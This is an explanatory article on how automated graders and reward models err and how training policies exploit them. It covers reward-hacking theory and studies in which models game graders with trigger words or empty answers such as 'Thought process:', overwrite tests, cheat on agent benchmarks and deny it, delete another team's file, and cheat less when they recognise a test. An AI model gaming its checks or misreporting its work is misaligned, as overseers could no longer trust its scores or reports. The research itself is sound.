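# How automated graders come to reward poor answers, and how rule-based and neural checks are combined to prevent it

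## Automated graders and the two ways they err

An automated grader is a program or model that scores a language model's answers without a person reading them. Companies and researchers use graders to compare models, to pick one answer out of many, and to supply the feedback from which models learn. A grader can err by accepting a bad answer, which is a false positive, or by rejecting a good one, which is a false negative. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports false positives in which language models acting as graders sometimes marked a lone colon as a correct solution to a reasoning problem.

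Automated graders are most familiar as a way to compare models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. The grader gives each model a mark for its answers. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives a model real bug reports from popular Python projects. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. A product can also generate several answers to a question and show the user the one its grader scores highest. In training, the mark becomes the reward, the number that the training procedure pushes the model to increase. A grading error does more harm in training than on a benchmark because it changes the model as well as the score.

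### What a grader compares an answer with

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, sorts graders by what they compare an answer with. The simplest kind, the answer checker, extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form, and tests whether it equals a reference answer known to be correct. It may compare the two as strings, check that they agree within a numerical tolerance, or use symbolic algebra. The model usually has to give its answer in a format that lets the checker find it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such format, in which the model must put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box.

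Other checks run a computer program on a set of test cases, or pass a mathematical proof to a proof assistant such as Lean, software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes a proof assistant as a sound, deterministic verifier, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs and gives the same verdict every time. All of these checks, from string comparison to Lean, are rule-based, which means they are hand-written programs that need no neural network to reach a verdict.

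*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most tasks have no sound checker, apart from code with tests, formal proofs and problems with an answer key, and that existing graders score a proxy for correctness. Even a test suite is a proxy, since it is finite and a wrong program can pass it.

When rules can't score an answer, a neural network does. The quickest way to build a model-based grader is to prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge. In the setup Zhao and colleagues studied, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs YES or NO. The training software turns YES into a reward of 1 and NO into 0.

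A reward model takes more work because it has to be trained for the job on examples of better and worse answers. For helpfulness, *DeepSeek-R1* trained a network to give each answer a single score, using 66,000 pairs of answers in which another language model had clearly preferred one to the other. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

Most reward models score a whole answer, but a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes using another function to combine the step scores into one score for the response. Training can also use the step scores separately. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) credits each word fragment with the scores of its own step and every later step, so a bad step halfway through a solution also lowers the credit for the text before it.

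Model-based graders also differ in how they give a verdict. A generative grader writes text, often a chain of reasoning, before the verdict or as the verdict. A discriminative grader outputs a label or score directly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

### References and scoring formats

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the judge a reference answer for factual tasks in which it may lack reliable knowledge. Otherwise, the judge has to work out the answer itself or rely on how the response reads. Comparing the response with a reference should be much easier, but judges can still make mistakes. The judges that accepted a colon had been given the correct answer.

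A binary grader returns pass or fail, a pointwise judge puts one answer on a scale, say from 1 to 10, and a pairwise judge picks the better of two answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that pairwise ranking is central to collecting preferences, whereas pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution. To grade a solution, the grader has to notice a missing step and decide how much credit the rest deserves.

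With a rubric, the grader marks an answer against a list of written criteria, one by one, instead of judging its overall quality. *Open Rubric System* (2026) credits this method with making evaluation easier to interpret. Partial credit is also useful in training. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service that the company is retiring, recommends a smooth score over a pass/fail one because gradual increases in the score indicate which changes helped.

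### Why flexible graders came into use

A checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, even though they are equal. A programmer can fix that case with a rule that converts fractions, but matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes" needs another rule for units. Matching 0.5π with 90° is a further case, because they are the same angle but not the same number. Huang and colleagues, who give the last two examples, point out that comprehensive rules take time and expertise to write and that even carefully written sets of rules miss edge cases.

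Such misses can distort a published result. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the company fixed the grading and other bugs and ran it in a less restrictive software setup. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from fixing the rigid matching, but the first score was far below what the model could do.

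A language model handles "180 minutes" without a special rule. It can also grade essays and customer-service replies, for which no one could write the rules. But model-based graders are more expensive than code, they may grade the same answer differently each time, and their makers need to calibrate them against human graders. Anthropic therefore advises using deterministic graders where possible and language models where the task needs them.

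More flexible graders also tend to err in the opposite direction from rigid ones. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting good answers, while generative judges mostly err by accepting bad ones. But the survey also includes rule-based checks that accept too many bad answers because they test only a convenient stand-in for the task, and a reward model that rejects far too many correct answers.

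### Error rates, precision and recall

Four numbers describe these errors, and they are easy to mix up. The example below uses invented counts. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers, 400 good and 600 bad.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Bad answers | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 370 | 630 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of bad answers that the grader accepts, here 30 out of 600, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of good answers that it rejects, here 60 out of 400, or 15%. Recall is the share of good answers that it accepts, which is 100% minus the false negative rate, or 85%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are good, here 340 out of 370, or 92%.

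Precision depends on the mix of answers as well as on the grader. If the same grader is given a much harder set of questions, and only 40 of the 1,000 answers are good, it accepts 34 good answers and 48 bad ones at the same error rates. Precision drops to 41%, so more than half of the answers it rewards are wrong. Its overall accuracy still rises from 91% to nearly 95%, because most answers are bad and it rejects most bad answers. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide how many of the rewarded answers are bad, which is the error that matters in training.

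Calculating these numbers requires first deciding which answers are good. Researchers do this with a trusted check, which is a more reliable and usually more expensive grader. Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to label 8,000 examples. They compared its labels with those of two human annotators on a separate sample of 1,000 and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

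What counts as a good response is also a choice. A response that reaches the right number through faulty steps is a true positive if the aim is a correct final answer but, as Gupta and Joshi observe, a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning.

### How a grader's score trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, without requiring it to see worked solutions. The model, called the policy, receives a question and writes several answers, and the grader scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with new questions.

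The method can be very effective. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experiment in which a model was trained with rewards from rule-based checks. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and after 10,400 steps the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A raw score does not tell the procedure how hard to push. A reward of 1 means little if every answer to the question earned it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, deals with this by comparing each answer with the others to the same question. An older method trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect; GRPO simply uses the group's average. For answer *i* with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

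Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards of the whole group. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The full procedure also limits the size of each update and penalises the policy for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

If the grader accepts four answers in a group of 16, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts only one, that answer's advantage is about +3.9. If it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of the method's biases that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers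 are right or nearly all are wrong.

When only one of 16 answers to a very hard question passes, that answer may be a rare success or a false positive. The formula uses only the grader's scores, so it pushes the policy toward the answer equally strongly in both cases.

Best-of-*n* selection uses a grader to choose among a model's answers, without training the model. In the definition from *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), a model writes *n* answers, the grader scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A larger *n* gives the model more chances to write a correct answer, but also more chances to write a wrong one that the grader overrates.

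### Inaccurate, biased and gameable

People often call a grader "unreliable" without saying which of several faults they mean. A grader is inaccurate if it makes many errors, whatever their pattern. In the simplest case, the errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random errors as independent of the question and the response once the true verdict is fixed. A grader would make such errors if it judged every response correctly but then reversed a share of its verdicts at random.

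A model can still learn from a grader whose errors are random. With the rates in the table above, a good answer gets an average reward of 0.85 and a bad one 0.05. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.05 they share and leaves a gap of 0.80, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Gupta and Joshi use this quantity, known as Youden's index, to measure how much of the signal remains. As long as it is above zero, the average update still favours good answers.

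A biased grader errs in a consistent direction because of something unrelated to quality. Judges that compare two answers may favour whichever comes first. To guard against this when building its helpfulness data, the *DeepSeek-R1* team asked the judge about each pair four times, with the order chosen at random. Rubrics have a similar problem. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that language models prefer score options in particular positions on the list, so the mark depends partly on the order of the options. Shuffling the options a few times reduces the error for most models.

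A policy cannot take advantage of that kind of bias, because rewording an answer does not move it up the list. But if a reward model favours long answers, the policy can write longer ones, so the DeepSeek team matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in their training data. A grader is gameable when it has false positives, or inflated scores, that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the policy as well as the grader, because one model may easily trigger a weakness that another never does.

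When the policy exploits such an error, the result is reward hacking, in which the grader's score rises without a matching improvement in task performance. OpenAI describes the symptom as a model scoring well with the model-based grader but poorly with human experts.

A checker biased towards rejection may reject correct answers in a certain format. The policy can learn to avoid that format, but it still has to solve the problem to get the reward.

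A grader can be both accurate and exploitable. Suppose it accepts any answer containing an odd phrase that appears in one of every 10,000 test answers. The flaw adds about a hundredth of a percentage point to the measured false positive rate. Once a policy has learned to write the phrase every time, the false positive rate is 100%. Random errors cannot grow like this, because no answer triggers them. Huang and colleagues found that some graders that they and others had trained specifically to check answers were more accurate than general-purpose models on a fixed set of examples, but easier to hack once a policy began to train against them.

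## Why optimisation finds a grader's errors

A grader that does well on a fixed set of examples can fail once a policy trains against it. A learned grader gets its accuracy from ordinary answers, written by people and models before anyone optimised against it. A policy can write far more varied answers, and training and best-of-*n* selection favour those that score well, whether or not they deserve to. If the grader overrates some unusual answers, optimisation will therefore tend to move towards them, and the grader's measured error rate will no longer apply.

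A reward model is, almost by definition, a grader trained on ordinary answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained theirs on up to 90,000 pairs of answers that the policy had written before they began to optimise it. A policy with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments could write 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers 100 fragments long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of the rest. Graders can also get worse as the answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader, used without reference answers, whose rate of rejecting bad answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

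The more answers a system chooses from, the more likely they are to include one that the grader wrongly scores highly. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets the grader's top score. If the system picks the best of 10 answers, the 10 will include such an answer on about 1% of questions. If it picks the best of 1,000, that rises to about 63%, with the same grader and the same policy.

With a pass/fail grader, a false positive gets the same reward as a correct answer, so optimisation favours it only if it is easier to produce. A policy that answers a fifth of its questions correctly gets an average reward of 0.2, but it would get 1.0 by writing a phrase that the grader accepts on every question. A grader with a continuous scale is more vulnerable to exploitation, because a bad answer can outscore all the good ones. We should therefore expect exploitation mainly on hard tasks where the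 grader is easy to fool.

### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

A grader's score is a proxy for the true reward, meaning the quality its designer cares about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

V_proxy(π) < V_proxy(π′) and V_true(π) > V_true(π′)

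where V is the total reward a policy can expect. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress and is a loss. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

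That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, earns 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom half the time, earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Over the set of all policies that may act at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a policy can't learn anything from a constant reward. This is because expected reward is a sum over the things a policy does, weighted by how often it does them. A slight change in those weights can always trade a little of what the proxy counts for a lot of what it leaves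 out, or the reverse. The result covers language models because they sample their answers at random. For any finite set of policies, however, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem's standard is very strict. A proxy fails if a harmful step exists anywhere, even if training would never take it, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a more practical test that starts from a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This definition captures the worst outcome, in which training makes the model worse, but misses a policy that improves a little and then stalls because the grader has stopped distinguishing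 good answers from bad.

### How far a policy can go before the harm begins

Gao and colleagues measured that turning point. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved. The large model's scores rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

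They plotted the true score R against a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. Two formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much each unit of movement gains early on, and β how quickly the grader's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the grader. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = 4. For best-of-*n* the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so this peak corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The researchers chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

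The fall after the peak is informative, because independent noise would not cause it. Suppose the grader's score is the true quality X plus an unrelated error Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers that score x, the average true quality is then

E[X | score = x] = x × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the score is real. More noise shrinks the real share but never makes it negative, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error must be involved, or at least noise with a different distribution.

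These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now dated, and their "truth" was itself a learned grader. Later work has extended them in both respects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

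Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used an exact measure of the truth instead of a learned one. Their policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by naming the features of the situation that determined the decision. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered. One of their flawed graders checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise naming irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the score from that grader was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, the policy named eight features when only three determined the decision. Two runs trained with the exact grader from the same starting point reached true scores of 0.838 and 0.905.

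### Random errors and the J index

Errors unrelated to what the policy writes do much less damage, and a short derivation shows why. Let the true reward be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let p and n be the grader's false positive and false negative rates. A bad answer then earns p on average and a good one earns 1 − n. One line covers both cases:

E[given reward | true reward] = p + (1 − p − n) × true reward

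Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant p and leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − p − n, which is Youden's index from the earlier example. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.) When J is zero, the grader accepts good and bad answers equally often, so the model can't learn anything from its rewards. When J is negative, the grader accepts bad answers more often than good ones.

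Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a theory of the whole training run. In their model, the probability that the policy gives wrong answers shrinks towards zero when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and grows until wrong answers dominate when J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome. The researchers found the same boundary at J = 0 in experiments on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards.

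On a fixed training budget, though, slower learning means a worse model. In those experiments, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with a clean grader. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so graders with the same J can do slightly different amounts of harm.

Some policies tolerate surprisingly noisy rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% when none were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed for 30% of questions, a level at which J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. Noise can also cause a permanent loss if training penalises movement away from the starting model. The penalty then balances the weakened reward signal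 before the policy reaches the performance it would have achieved with clean rewards, so longer training may not close the gap.

If the error rates are known, one can try to correct the reward by rearranging the formula. The corrected reward, (given reward − p) / J, equals the true reward on average, but dividing by a small J magnifies the random variation. The correction must come after GRPO standardises the rewards, because standardising cancels any constant shift or rescaling. Cai and colleagues tested this correction and another that needs only the false negative rate, which they estimated by using a small model to recheck about a tenth of the grader's rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, the second correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the planted false negatives depended on format. With real graders, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

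These corrections fail when a single pair of error rates doesn't describe the grader's errors. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the policy's own typical mistakes, so the grader consistently accepted particular wrong answers to particular questions. A correction failed even when they gave it the true error rates. None of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey tested either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. The corrections are likely to have trouble with these, because a rate measured before training describes answers that the policy may soon stop writing.

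### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a question. Three are serious attempts that fail and the fourth is empty, but the grader gives the empty answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so GRPO gives the empty answer an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each attempt about −0.58. The policy becomes more likely to write nothing and less likely to attempt an answer, even if one of the attempts went wrong only in its last line.

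If one attempt had been correct, it and the empty answer would each have received the same +1. Once all four answers are empty, the updates stop, so training can't correct the policy.

Egashira and colleagues studied this process under controlled conditions, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always compute correctly. They planted errors in the grader one at a time. Some errors were random, while others depended on the answer. For example, the grader might accept anything that contained a certain word. The table gives the share of new questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly after training, compared with 20.6% before.

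| Error planted in the grader | Correct after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

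The random errors and the formatting error only delayed learning. The policy dropped the formatting that the grader rejected and then improved as usual. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English did not stop learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while the second model, OLMo3-7B, inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

When the grader accepted near misses or "Certainly", the policy improved for a while, then plateaued once nearly every answer passed, because the grades no longer differed enough to learn from. When it accepted "Python", performance collapsed to far below that of the untrained model. The same pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters.

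The word "python" did much more harm than "Certainly" because the policy also learned the behaviour that usually goes with it. The policy could have added "python" to a correct solution, as it did with "Certainly", without making the solution worse. Instead of doing the arithmetic, it wrote Python-like code, which nothing executed, and made up the output. Training had rewarded this habit along with the word.

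To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the answers yᵢ in Sₜ

Sₜ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each would have received from a perfect grader. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers then trained OLMo3-7B many times, using a different three-word phrase as the trigger in each run. Four of the runs show how the value interacts with the phrase's initial frequency.

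| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

When a phrase was associated with good arithmetic, it spread and the policy plateaued, whether or not the phrase was common. "Let me verify" was associated with worse answers and was fairly rare, so the policy dropped it and trained normally. "Reason step by" was just as unhelpful but twice as common, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt over and over without answering.

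Error rates measured before training would not have identified the dangerous graders. In one test, the researchers restricted the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but gave worse results, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Arunkumar and colleagues predicted better with a different measurement. For each grader, they estimated how often it ranks the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tends to overrate or underrate. Among graders that misranked equally often, those that overrate did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrate. Overrating still did more damage when the researchers repeated the work with other software and models, but the size of the damage changed. The damage from the grader that ignored irrelevant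 features was 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats, and they could not find out why.

### What limits the search

A policy can exploit a grader's flaw only if it can produce an answer that triggers it. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, the model never produced the triggering word, "python", and training went as if the flaw did not exist. Flaws that depended on an answer's exact length were also hard to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

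This protection can disappear when the training data changes. Khalifa and colleagues let models overwrite the tests that graded them. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance levelled off. The researchers then had six models imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, but two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

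Another safeguard is to keep the policy close to its starting point. The results of Gao and colleagues partly support this, since the true score rises before it falls as the policy moves away. But in their experiments, penalising distance worked much like stopping the training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Someone still has to decide where to stop, and they can't tell from the grader's score alone.

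Some exploits also require very little change from the starting model. If a share q of that model's answers contains a trigger, a policy that writes only those answers has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from it. The trigger "reason step by" appears in 12.8% of answers, which gives a divergence of about 2.1, roughly the same as picking the best of 20 answers. A trigger found in one answer in 10,000 gives 9.2. A limit on KL divergence can therefore exclude rare exploits, but excluding common ones would also rule out much of the improvement that training is meant to produce.

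Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models, and those with more training data, led to higher true scores. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a small one, which is evidence that stronger policies do not automatically exploit their graders more, at least for models of that generation. Size helps prompted judges less reliably, and larger ones still accept some stock phrases.

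Using a trusted check occasionally is a more direct remedy. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader on one training step in ten and the flawed one on the rest. Training that would have plateaued was then only delayed. The same mix slowed the collapse caused by "python" but didn't prevent it. Preventing it took the perfect grader on every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. All its answers then passed the flawed grader, so it learned only from the steps with the perfect grader.

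### Whether newer models exploit graders less

Training has fewer chances to reinforce a shortcut if the model rarely tries it, so it matters how often current models try shortcuts. Researchers usually measure this by giving finished models tasks that contain a loophole.

Exploit rates measured in the first half of 2026 varied widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with built-in shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% to 22.3%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) hid answers and bugs in text-based games and found an average exploit rate of 17.2% across 12 models. In most of the latter paper's tests, models cheated more as the games got harder, which fits the prediction that models exploit loopholes when honest work brings little reward. But how a model treated one loophole did little to predict how it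 would treat another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a file containing the solution, yet it exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of runs.

Cheating rates were much higher on cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 of these tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time legitimately. Instructions that listed forbidden methods and threatened failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when given such an instruction. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models in the same field, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them denied their cheating when asked.

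On at least one test, the newest models look much better, though the improvement is uneven across companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company launched in December 2026, lists cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The slightly older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report in Ukrainian, also gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The test has 25 scenarios, and fooling a scorer is not the only behaviour it counts as cheating. One agent freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was using.

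Those two Claude models differed in a test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher who writes as peralice (2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds up, some of the recent improvement may reflect models recognising a test, and their cheating rates in ordinary use would be higher than the published ones. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from an established benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, by doing much of its work outside the part of the program that the grader measured.

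Most of these tests examine one model working alone, but cheating rates can change a great deal when agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents cheated.

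## Empty and generic answers that pass

The agents that cheated in those tests at least did some work. A degenerate answer contains none. It may be a blank, a punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" with no solution after it. (The equivalent for an agent is to do nothing, which some rule-based checks also pass.)

A degenerate answer fits every question equally well and tells the reader nothing. It differs from a wrong attempt, which commits to an answer that the grader can compare with the right one, and from an honest refusal, such as "I don't know", which doesn't answer the question but tells the reader something true. A designer may want to score an honest refusal above a confident mistake.

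Researchers who count degenerate answers need a definition that a program can apply. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) treated a response to a mathematics problem as an ordinary attempt if it gave a final answer in a box or contained real mathematical work, defined as at least three digits or two mathematical expressions.

### The training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The 7B model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a small penalty for such drift.

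The researchers then gave the trained policy about 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the rest were variations on these phrases. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

### Ten answers with no content

To see whether other graders had the same weakness, the researchers submitted each of ten answers as the entire response to every question in five benchmarks. Four of the answers were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Three of the benchmarks were mathematical: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (competition problems from 1983 to 2024). The other two, Multi-subject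 RLVR and NaturalReasoning, covered general knowledge and reasoning.

All the judges had the reference answer, and the general-purpose models were prompted to output NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. None of the ten answers is ever right, so every YES is a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false positive rate over all ten answers and five benchmarks, and its worst single result. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

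| Grader | Average false positive rate | Worst rate | Where the worst rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
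| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

A low average rate of accepting empty or generic answers gives little protection if a policy can find the answer that is accepted most often. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, almost never accepted a full stop as an answer but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems.

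An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the weakness. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human annotators with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and it scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a public test of graders that use reference answers. Blocking the ten strings would not remove the weakness, because phrases with similar meanings can also pass. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for such phrases, and GPT-4o accepted one they found, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the GSM8K questions.

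### Results on newer graders

Some newer open models have the same problem. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tried the ten answers on Qwen3-30B, and at least one worked on 79% to 98% of questions, depending on the benchmark. These figures are naturally higher than the averages in the table because only one of the ten answers has to work. In training runs with the same judge, some policies learned to submit empty answers.

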